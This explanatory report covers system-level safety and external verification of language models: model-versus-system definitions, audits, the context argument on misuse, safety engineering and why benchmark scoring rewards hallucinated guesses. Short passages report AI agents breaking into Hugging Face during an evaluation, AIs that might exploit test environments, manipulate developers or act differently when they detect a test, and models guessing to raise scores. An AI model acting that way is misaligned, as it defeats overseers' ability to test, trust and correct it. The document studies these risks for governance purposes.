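# System-level safety and external verification in the governance of language models

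## What makes up a language-model system, and what can be checked from outside

Large language models are computer programs that generate text. Companies build them into products that answer questions, write software and operate other programs, and some of those products are used where a mistake can injure someone. System-level safety means assessing the model together with its instructions, documents and tools, the checks on its output, and the people who use and run it. External verification, a companion approach, means that someone or something other than the model tests its output or its makers' claims about it.

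Both approaches matter most in safety-critical applications, where failure can cause death, injury, or serious damage to property or the environment. Each of these uses needs approval from someone such as a chief pharmacist, a plant manager, or a regulator. That person is usually asked to approve a finished product that contains a model, rather than the model alone, so it helps to know what each part of the product does.

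### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) describes the process for policymakers. Software splits the input into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The model processes all of them together and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the response is complete. Because of the draw, the same question can produce different answers.

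*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, explains the setting that governs the draw. Its name is temperature and its symbol is τ. If z_i is the model's raw score for token i, the chance of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

A low temperature (τ) favours the tokens that already score highest, and a high τ spreads probability more evenly. In an invented example where each city is one token, a model at τ = 1 completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 60 per cent of the time, Sydney 30 and Melbourne 10, so it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.5 the figures become roughly 78, 20 and 2, and the error rate falls to about 22 per cent. If the model had instead started with Sydney at 60 and Canberra at 30, the same change in temperature would raise the error rate from 70 per cent to about 80. Temperature changes how varied the text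 is, and no step in the loop looks up facts.

The scores come from training. Developers run the model on billions or trillions of examples, mostly text from the internet, and adjust its weights (the numerical strengths of its internal connections) so that it better predicts missing or following words. They then train it further on smaller datasets and adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements.

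Fourie and colleagues compare a language model to a calculator, with the large difference that a calculator returns the correct number and a language model returns a plausible continuation of a text. Plausible continuations are often true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence backed by 29 governments, finds that leading systems perform at or above expert level on standardised tests in a range of subjects but still sometimes give false information. Researchers use the term hallucination for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Fourie and colleagues warn that such errors are hard to spot because the wording stays confident and fluent even when the sources and figures are invented.

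### What a deployment adds

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper on the software around models, describes the model as a function, y = LM(c), that takes a context c and returns an output y. Nearly everything else in a deployment either shapes c or acts on y.

The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before every question. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in a chosen collection and adds them to the context, which the model then continues. Filters block or alter unsuitable output. The software may also treat part of y as a command to a tool, such as a calculator or a database. Permissions determine which tools the output can trigger and what those tools can change. The software adds the tool's result to c and runs the model again.

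The harness is the program that manages this traffic. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, distinguish it from the scaffold, the software that develops plans and proposes actions. The harness controls the information, tools, permissions and network connections available for carrying them out.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 policy, standards and regulatory documents. They found the existing definitions so muddled that they wrote their own. Under their test, a component of the system belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters. The architecture also counts, because the parameters can't compute anything without it. The model therefore includes the weights but not the system prompt, the retrieval database or the temperature setting. Whether a filter counts depends on whether it is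 a small trained model or a set of hand-written rules. The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line, stating that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface.

Product names and developers' documents blur the distinction between a model and a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" with GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filtering in the product. Anyone using test results from such a document needs to check what the developer tested.

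The distinction between model and system also matters in practice. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data in GPT-3.5's training set. OpenAI restored the service by adding disclosures to the product. Sun and colleagues observe that the data may have stayed in the model, since the remedy changed only the system around it.

Their definition of a system covers only the interface and the configuration behind it, which is too narrow for a safety decision. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outside verifier should record about the system under review. The list includes the users, the operators, the people the system may affect, and who holds the authority to decide. It also includes the version, components, data, tools, controls and permitted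 uses, along with anything the verifier left out. In this wider sense, a system is the model together with its instructions, tools, data, permissions, checks, users and operators in one deployment. The boundary is still partly a matter of choice. Lu and Bengio call it relative, since an agent with its own guardrails may be the whole system in one assessment and a component in another.

A hospital might give its nurses a language-model assistant for questions about drug doses. A nurse would type a question on a ward computer and read an answer that names its source.

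| Part | In the invented hospital assistant | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A general-purpose language model that the hospital rents over the internet | The model's developer |
| Instructions | Standing text that limits answers to drug doses and requires a source for each | The hospital's pharmacists |
| Documents | The hospital's own drug guide and the manufacturers' leaflets | The hospital's pharmacists |
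| Tools | A dose calculator and a lookup of the patient's age, weight and kidney function | The hospital's IT department |
| Permissions | Access to read the patient record, with no means of altering it, prescribing a drug or operating a pump | The hospital's IT department |
| Checks | A program that compares each dose in an answer with a table of limits, and a pharmacist on call | The hospital's pharmacists |

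The users are ward nurses. Some have worked there for years, and others are agency nurses on their first shift. The operators are the pharmacists, who keep the documents and the table of limits current, and the IT staff, who run the software. Patients never use the assistant, but they receive the doses.

### Safety work inside the model

Before a hospital attaches anything to a model, the developer has tried to make the model itself behave well. This model-internal safety work begins with the training data. Developers filter out material that could teach dangerous abilities or expose private information. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, lists sexual content and sensitive personal data among the material Beam's developer removed.

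Developers later train the model on human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they rate highly. People sometimes rate flattery highly, so this method can produce models that pander to the user. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to handle them, although attackers keep finding new ones. In unlearning, developers try to suppress a particular ability the model has already acquired, such as the ability to help with biological weapons. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to abstain, which means saying they do not know instead of giving an answer.

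Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods of training models to refuse requests, using three openly available models. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, that did not reduce general capability, and that engineers could correct with small, targeted edits. None of the methods achieved all three goals. The models had only eight or nine billion parameters each, so the result is better evidence that combining these properties is difficult than of what the largest developers can achieve.

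A great advantage of work inside the model is that it carries over to every product that uses the model. But a hospital that rents its model cannot do this work and can seldom inspect it. Kalkar and colleagues note that organisations adopting AI rarely have access to the developer information they would need to evaluate a system in its own setting.

### Two senses of external verification

External verification is any test of a system's outputs, or of its makers' claims, that does not rely on the model's own assertions. These two kinds of test involve different people and happen at different times.

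An external check is a component or person outside the model that examines an output or action before it takes effect. Examples include content filters and people who review a system's decisions and can override them. In the hospital, external checks include the program with the table of dose limits and a pharmacist who reads an answer before a nurse acts on it.

In an independent assessment, a body that neither built nor sells a system examines the system or the company behind it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a vocabulary for this work in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, is true. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or its operator. An assessment involves verification, evaluation or both. An audit is a systematic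 assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to give others assurance about them. For the most capable models, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to non-public information.

The strengths of external checks and independent assessments hardly overlap. An external check can run on every answer, but it catches only the kinds of error it was built to catch and reveals nothing about how the developer trained the model. An independent assessor can read training records and interview staff, but is not on the ward to check every answer. Assessments can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when the auditor reached it may mislead within days or weeks, as the software and its users change. Kalkar and colleagues would require a fresh review whenever an updated version goes into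 service, and would not let a finding transfer automatically to a different workflow, customer base or group of users.

Kalkar and colleagues disagree with Brundage and colleagues, at least in emphasis, about whom to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, covers companies that develop the most capable models and sets aside those that merely deploy them. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to attach to a defined service. In their example, a single model both drafts emails and screens job applicants, and only the screening may need an outside verifier. On that view, the hospital's assistant can properly be assessed in its own right. But Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit of a downstream company, such as the hospital, is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system. They also accept that high-risk settings need their own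 assessments. Together, the two papers imply that both the underlying model and the hospital's service need assessment, and the hospital controls only its own service.

### Verification and validation

Systems engineers distinguish verification from validation, though everyday speech treats them as the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials, gives the usual shorthand for each. Verification ("did I build the system right?") means checking whether the system meets its specification, the written definition of what it should do. Validation ("did I build the right system?") means checking whether the specification and the finished product meet the needs of users, developers or society. In a safety-critical application, those needs include a system that serves its purpose without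 hurting anyone.

A system can meet its specification and still be unsafe. Suppose a lift-maintenance firm specifies an assistant that quotes only from the manufacturer's manual. Inspectors sample a thousand answers and find every quotation exact, so the assistant passes verification. A mechanic then points out that half the lifts in the city are an older type, which the manual does not cover. The assistant does what the specification asks, but following its answers could still get someone hurt. The mechanic noticed the problem because he knew the lifts, and more sampling against the same specification would not have revealed it.

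A language model on its own is hard to verify because it is trained to produce likely text, and that objective does not define correct drug doses or safe repairs. Someone can write such a specification for a deployment by stating what the product must and must not do in one setting.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cautions that other authors define these terms differently. Brundage and colleagues, for example, apply "verification" to any specific claim a company makes, whether or not it appears in a specification.

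### Three claims about safety and outside checks

The case for looking beyond the model has a compact statement in a paper mainly about something else. De Mijolla, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Language hooks*, present a method for running small programs between the sentences that a model generates, to correct or add to the text. A short section on ethics at the end makes three broader claims:

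1. Safety is a property of the system as a whole, and not solely of the language model.
2. External validation of a model's outputs, independent of the model and open to inspection, can support the governance of language models, particularly in safety-critical applications.
3. Nobody should rely on language models as their sole source of information. Researchers should find transparent ways to connect them with external tools, so that independent verification of their outputs is possible.

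De Mijolla and colleagues present these as beliefs, in a few sentences, and their experiments relate to them only indirectly. They tested their method on school mathematics and encyclopaedia-style questions, using a version of GPT-3.5 that is now several generations old. None of the tests involved a safety-critical application.

They recommend using external validation alongside safety work inside the model, such as data collection and training on human feedback. Their conclusion goes further than their ethics section, predicting that external validation will become the dominant approach for certain applications. They use "validation" to mean checking a model's output as the text appears, which is closer to what engineers call verification. Their claim about governance is therefore about external checks, not independent assessment of a system or its maker.

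## Deciding whether to judge the model or the whole system

De Mijolla and colleagues state that safety belongs to the whole system, but they give almost no argument for it. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, had already argued for it in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024). They objected to work across the field that assumed someone could examine a model and say whether it is safe. Companies attacked their own models before release to find faults, researchers tried to repair the models' refusals, and policymakers looked for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous.

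The dispute matters in practice to an assessor with limited time. If the danger lies in how a ward uses a model, a hospital that studies only the model's published test results will approve that use without having examined it.

### The argument from context

Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in what surroundings.
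2. The model often has no access to those facts, and a person with bad intentions can withhold them.
3. Without those facts, a model cannot reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones.
4. Therefore nobody can settle whether an AI is safe by examining or adjusting the model alone, and most defences against misuse have to sit outside it.

Phishing is their main example. A phishing email might tell its recipient that a project deadline is close and that she must open an attachment. Every word could appear in a genuine message from a colleague. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link, and the model that drafts the email never receives either. A developer who wanted the model to refuse all phishing emails would have to make it refuse to write emails in general, which would also block marketing emails and many other legitimate uses. The attacker has not tricked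 the model or broken any safeguard, so stronger safeguards against trickery would not help.

Narayanan and Kapoor would defend against malicious email where it arrives, using scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, later advised in response to US government guidance that model developers should also help, by identifying where attackers would use a model's output and giving early access to the people who defend those places.

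Language models now also handle incoming mail. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models as email agents, using 10 styles of system prompt and 220,000 trials. The combination of model and prompt strongly affected how much phishing got through. One model let through fewer than 1 per cent of phishing messages with its best prompt and many more with others. A buyer who knew only which model a product used would therefore miss much of what determined its security.

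The argument supports two conclusions. The first, that an assessor must specify a setting before asking whether an AI is safe, follows from premise 1 alone. The second, that a designer should not leave the decision about a request to the model, also needs premise 2, which describes how much information a product gives its model. Products can change how much they give, and some have.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to their rule. Sexual material depicting children is harmful however it is used, so they want developers to train models to refuse to produce it. They also make an exception for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader objected. A model cannot determine whether the person in a picture consented, so the case fits their rule. Many developers block all nude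 images anyway, because they lose little by doing so. The correction improves the argument by considering what a refusal loses as well as what information is available. When a blanket refusal loses little, a developer can act at the model without knowing the context.

The essay is mainly about misuse, but a hospital mainly fears error, such as a nurse asking an honest question and getting the wrong dose. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, and they leave that analysis to others. They also exclude overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice from their scope, and add that it makes sense to study models for such harms. Citing the essay's title as a reason to judge the hospital's assistant as a whole system therefore applies their conclusion to a case for which they did not defend it. Safety engineering offers better support for judging the whole system.

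### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) explains the distinction with a car. Cameras and image-analysis AI can run the adaptive cruise control and warn the driver about traffic in a blind spot. Neither job is critical to safety so long as a separate function prevents collisions, and that function can use radar and simple rules that engineers know how to test. If the AI misjudges a gap, the separate function steps in, perhaps more often than the driver would like. This makes the car unreliable, but engineers need far less proof to accept an AI whose errors are a nuisance than one whose errors are dangerous. Nuclear plants have long used the same arrangement, with a dedicated trip system that shuts the reactor down under certain conditions.

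Winther and Fredriksen also see a drawback in trying to prove that an AI is itself safe. Engineers must restrict the AI to methods they can analyse or rules they can write down, and these restrictions take away some of the ability that made it worth having.

They cover machinery but leave out how people and AI interact. The car has radar to measure the distance to an obstacle, but a hospital has no comparable instrument for checking whether an answer about drugs is correct. Its table of dose limits would stop a tenfold overdose but pass a normal dose of the wrong drug.

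Bloomfield and Rushby apply the distinction to language models in their October 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. Both have long experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight control, and they start from the principle that testing such systems is not enough. Engineers also need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has its required properties. Nobody has that knowledge of a large neural network, so Bloomfield and Rushby treat the network as an untrusted black box and look for assurance in the system around it.

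Bloomfield and Rushby arrange systems on a scale by how much of each system is AI, which affects how much assurance the rest of the system can provide. At one end are systems that use AI only for perception, such as self-driving cars. These have much conventional engineering around their cameras, some of which can guard against the AI's mistakes. Further along are systems that use AI for one specific purpose, such as logistics. Engineers can work out from that purpose what harm a failure could cause, and therefore how dependable the system has to be.

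The next group is products that are little more than a wrapper around a general language model, such as the hospital's assistant. Bloomfield and Rushby think that safeguards inside the model, where people often expect them to be, will always be incomplete, because the model has a huge number of individually rare defects, and neither further training nor better prompts will remove them all. At the far end of the scale, a general model with some instructions and the ability to press buttons does whatever a person could do at a computer. A correct result is then hard even to define, and the system can cause harm by working well for the wrong person.

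Bloomfield and Rushby think that as AI makes up more of a system, developers should shift their effort from making the AI itself safe to using it safely, whereas developers tend to do the opposite.

Their argument is most convincing at the perception end, where conventional engineering can provide the safeguards. For tasks further from perception, they concede that checking the AI's work will probably take more AI, and they ask for checkers that differ from the system they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. Demonstrating that reliability means judging a model. "Safe use" therefore still requires judging models, but it can make the job much easier. Testing whether a checker can match a dose to a drug guide is simpler than testing whether a model can answer anything a nurse might type.

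Bloomfield and Rushby end by urging people to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI". Earlier, they call internal tuning welcome and necessary, though insufficient. Their argument supports only the milder statement. If a check misses one wrong dose in twenty, a model that makes half as many errors of the same kinds still halves the number that get past the check.

### Accidents in which every part works

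Accident researchers came to distrust assessing systems one component at a time long before language models existed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies their work to AI. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.) The paper draws on Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that failure can be normal behaviour for a complex system. It also draws on Nancy Leveson, who holds that an accident can occur even when no component has failed, because parts that each meet their specification can together do something nobody intended. Safety scientists therefore describe safety as emergent, meaning that it depends on how the parts interact and cannot be established by assessing each part separately.

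The hospital's assistant could produce an accident of this kind. A nurse asks for the dose of a drug that the guide sets at 5 milligrams per kilogram. The lookup tool returns the latest weight on the patient's record, 80 kilograms, which a clinic entered four months ago. The calculator correctly gives 400 milligrams. The checking program passes this dose because it is below the adult limit of 500 milligrams, and the nurse gives it because it passed. But the patient has been ill and now weighs 65 kilograms, so the right dose is 325 milligrams. Every part met its specification, and even a model with a perfect score on a test of drug knowledge would not have prevented the error.

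Kroll and colleagues describe an American healthcare model that selected patients for extra care, using the cost of their past treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Much less is spent on Black patients in the United States for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated what they needed, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

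Evidence about a component can also fail to hold in a new setting. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, nobody explained the differences to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues put benchmark scores for fairness, safety or alignment in the same class as Boeing's evidence because both provide necessary facts about a component but do not establish that the whole system is safe.

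*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the same humanoid robot in a care home and a factory. In the care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its force. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. Engineers could not tell which safeguard the robot needs by examining the robot alone.

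McDermid and colleagues have found that it is hard to approve even a simple part for all its possible uses at once. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars, which a manufacturer might fit at each front wheel and on the rear axle, or at the rear only. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

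Judging the whole system can be taken too far, because some components matter enough to deserve their own inspection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that reducing hazards one component at a time may not reduce harm. It cites Hurricane Katrina, after which the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure had contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. But if the levees had held, those weak services would have had much less flooding to deal with.

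### When the model needs its own assessment

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within two months in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe holds that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either do not help. O'Keefe's claim is about where to act, while the context argument is mainly about where someone can answer a safety question. Both can be right, because a developer who trains a model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes may reduce the risk in every product that uses the model and still not know whether a given product is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that aligning models is not useless.

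The clearest reason to assess the model itself is that some outputs are harmful in any setting. Another reason applies when a developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone can then run the model without the filters, instructions and account checks in the developer's own product, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. Because there is then no single system to assess, someone has to judge the model before release. A sensible test would measure what a capable person could do with the model after removing every safeguard.

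Narayanan and Kapoor want assessors to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technology already allow. They want a separate estimate for each kind of misuse. Each estimate accounts for the world's defences as well as the model's weights, but it is still about a particular model.

Agents weaken premise 2 of the context argument. The model in the phishing example receives a request and returns text. An agent with a browser, a mailbox and stored files might build the fake login page, write the email and send it to 500 people. It would then have the context that Narayanan and Kapoor assumed was missing, and training it to stop at that point could prevent an attack.

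An attacker could still give the page to one agent and the email to another, or lie about the purpose. Such lies easily fool safeguards that infer a user's situation from the request, so *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity check or proof that the user belongs to a research institution. A virologist and a stranger could then get different treatment for the same question. These checks are part of the system, as are the permissions that determine what an agent can read.

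Wide permissions also make the model's own behaviour more important, because an agent may act before anyone reads its output. The hospital's assistant can read a patient's record but can't change anything, so the hospital doesn't currently need evidence about how the model behaves as an agent. It would need that evidence if the IT department later allowed the assistant to place drug orders.

### Harm before release, and the company as the unit

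*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argues that product regulation is inadequate for advanced AI because an assessor who examines finished products will miss any harm that happens earlier. A faulty brake line poses little danger to the public until the car is on public roads. But Korzekwa thinks an advanced AI might exploit a weakness in its test environment or manipulate its developers while they are still working on it. More than three years after Korzekwa wrote this, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated the episode in August 2026.

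Korzekwa also doubts the final inspection. In an experiment with simulated organisms, the researcher Charles Ofria measured how fast each mutant reproduced in a separate test environment and eliminated any that outpaced its parent. Reproduction rates rose anyway. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop reproducing in response, so a good result showed only how they behaved in the test.

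Korzekwa accepts that product rules may be useful alongside other measures. A hospital can do nothing about accidents in a developer's laboratory, so the objection matters more to governments, some of which regulate models or companies as well as products.

In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, Brundage, who is also first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, approves of the earlier move from judging models to judging systems but thinks assessors should go further and judge the company. Whether thieves can steal a model depends on company practices such as how quickly it patches its software and whether staff open work accounts on personal phones. A stream of requests about flaws in a code library might come from the people who maintain it or from a government agency planning to exploit them, and investigators may have to look beyond the system to find out which. A company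 may also keep its strongest model for its own use, so that no product launch prompts an outside review.

Brundage adds that companies change more slowly than their products. The leading developers had revised their published safety policies at most four times, by Brundage's count, while each launched more than four systems and altered many of them repeatedly. This reason is weaker than the others because policies are general, and one can stay the same while a product it covers gets worse.

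Brundage's "Volkswagen problem" is harder to answer. Volkswagen sold cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. Repeating the official test would never have exposed the deception, because the test didn't measure how the cars behaved on the road. An assessor who suspects something similar has to examine the company's records, its staff and the pressures on its engineers.

A careful, honest developer can still sell a good model to a hospital ward it isn't suited to. Brundage keeps system assessments in the larger review, arguing that nobody can tell whether a company follows its policies without sometimes examining the details.

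### Claims that have dated

Some of these writers' claims about what AI could do have become outdated faster than their arguments. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about creating pathogens was already easy to find online, and that the difficult steps were getting materials, growing the organism and spreading it. Later tests required more than facts that a search engine could supply. In 2025 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models were approaching the companies' own thresholds for serious risk. By 2026 models had outscored PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical abilities that an attacker could misuse. It is no longer adequate to describe models as offering only what is already on the internet. High scores do not establish that a novice could complete the laboratory work, however, and researchers still list studies of how much models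 help a would-be attacker among their priorities.

The context argument still holds, because a model cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker from a question about cell culture. But answering an attacker can now do more harm. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning about nude images, a developer can justify refusing a whole class of requests when the harm prevented outweighs the legitimate use lost. As models become more capable, that reasoning applies to more of biology than it did in 2024.

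Their judgement about cybersecurity should be read with the same care. They reported that open models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities, but by 2026 new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software more than tenfold.

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence was remote, because it "requires real intelligence" and current technology was a long way from providing it. They thought the urgent danger came from systems only a little more powerful than existing ones, acting together with people. By December 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and did a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Even if none of this is real intelligence, as Bloomfield and Rushby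 could argue, it is no longer sound to plan on the assumption that artificial general intelligence is remote.

Their advice to policymakers depends on that forecast, since they call the focus on speculative, long-term existential risk a distraction. Their engineering argument does not depend on it, because nobody understands these networks well enough to certify them, and a more capable network is no easier to certify.

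The engineering argument is weak in a different way, because it depends on something outside the model recognising a bad output and stopping it in time. This is harder when the model produces work its checkers cannot follow, or behaves differently because it has detected a test. A pharmacist can easily check a model's answer about a drug dose, but there may be nobody who can check its research on how to train its successor.

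### A rule for choosing the unit

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) lists four key questions for an assessor, starting with "What is the system?" A working rule is to ask, for each safety question, what could change the answer. If the answer would be the same in every product that contains the model, the assessor can settle it by examining the model. If a different prompt, tool, permission or group of users could change it, the assessor has to examine the system. If the answer depends on how the developer behaves, including whether it describes its product truthfully, the assessor has to examine the company.

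| Question about the hospital's assistant | Unit to examine | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model produce material that is harmful in any setting? | Model | The developer's tests, repeated by outsiders |
| How much drug knowledge does the model have without the hospital's documents? | Model | Tests of the model alone |
| How often does a wrong dose reach a nurse? | System | Trials with the hospital's own documents, tools and checks |
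| Would an agency nurse on a first shift notice a wrong dose? | System | Trials with such nurses |
| Is the model now in service the one the hospital tested? | Company | Version records, and a contract that requires notice of changes |
| Could an intruder at the developer alter the model? | Company | An outside review of the developer's security |

In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) warn regulators against judging a whole system by reading its system prompt. A prompt is easy to read and records what its author wanted, but the same instruction can have different effects in different models, and rewording it can change its effect. In the hospital's case, the assessor can test whether the system follows its instruction to answer only questions about doses.

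Good evidence about one unit cannot make up for missing evidence about another. A thousand correct answers on the ward do not guarantee that the developer will keep the same model in service next month. If the developer will not promise to notify the hospital of changes, the hospital can decline the product or restrict the assistant to questions where a pharmacist reads every answer before a nurse acts on it.

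## Finding out what the model knows and when it guesses

The hospital's assistant has a drug guide, but its search program will sometimes return the wrong passage, or none. The model still answers, using what it learned in training, and a nurse may not notice that the answer didn't come from the guide. An assessor therefore needs to know how much the model can recall without help, and how often it guesses when it can't.

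### Why a model trained on text makes false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model learns spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur in almost every document. Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a million of them doesn't help the model predict the next person's. If that birthday appeared in only one obituary, training may have left little trace of it. But a date nearly always follows the words "was born on", so the model supplies one.

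Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will make such errors even if every document it learned from is true. The proof relates writing to the easier job of sorting true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random falsehoods. The model can serve as the sorter if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The proof shows that

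err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

where err is the false share of the model's own output and err_iiv is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. (The subscript stands for "is it valid".) The term |V| / |E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. When the model has no information about a set of birthdays, it sorts about half the pile wrongly, so its error rate on them must be close to 100 per cent.

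For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many names in a sample occur only once, the sample has probably missed many more. The adult dose of a common painkiller may appear in thousands of documents, while the dose of a rarely used antifungal for a child with kidney failure might appear in one.

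Rare facts explain only some of a model's errors. Models have often invented book and article references, although publications tend to be mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Models also copy mistakes from their training text, and some miscount the letters in a word because they process tokens instead of letters.

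The proof covers models immediately after pretraining, so it does not show that hallucination is inevitable in a finished product. For example, a program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

### Why further training leaves the guessing in place

Developers train models further to reduce false answers, with some success. Kalai and colleagues think guessing persists after this training because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can't lower a model's score and may raise it. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave a little.

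*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), compares two OpenAI models on the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking the models by right answers alone puts o4-mini first and hides the fact that it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

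That is good evidence that the marking rewards guessing, but weaker evidence that it causes guessing, because neither paper compares otherwise identical models trained under different marking schemes. Three of the first paper's four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it, and OpenAI was always free to train its models under its own marking scheme, whatever the public leaderboards counted.

### When an answer is worth giving

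Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · L

which is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). Now choose the confidence, t, that an answer ought to have, and set the penalty at L = t / (1 − t). Then 1 + L equals 1 / (1 − t), so L / (1 + L) equals t, and answering pays only when p is greater than t.

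For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right should answer, because it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 70 per cent it would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline. Ordinary marking sets t at zero, which makes every guess worthwhile. A threshold of 0.99 raises the penalty to 99 points.

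The right confidence threshold depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. A hospital could set a high threshold for questions about doses and a lower one for questions about where the ward keeps its leaflets.

Writing the threshold into the instructions doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Newer models may do better, and a buyer can find out by running the same test.

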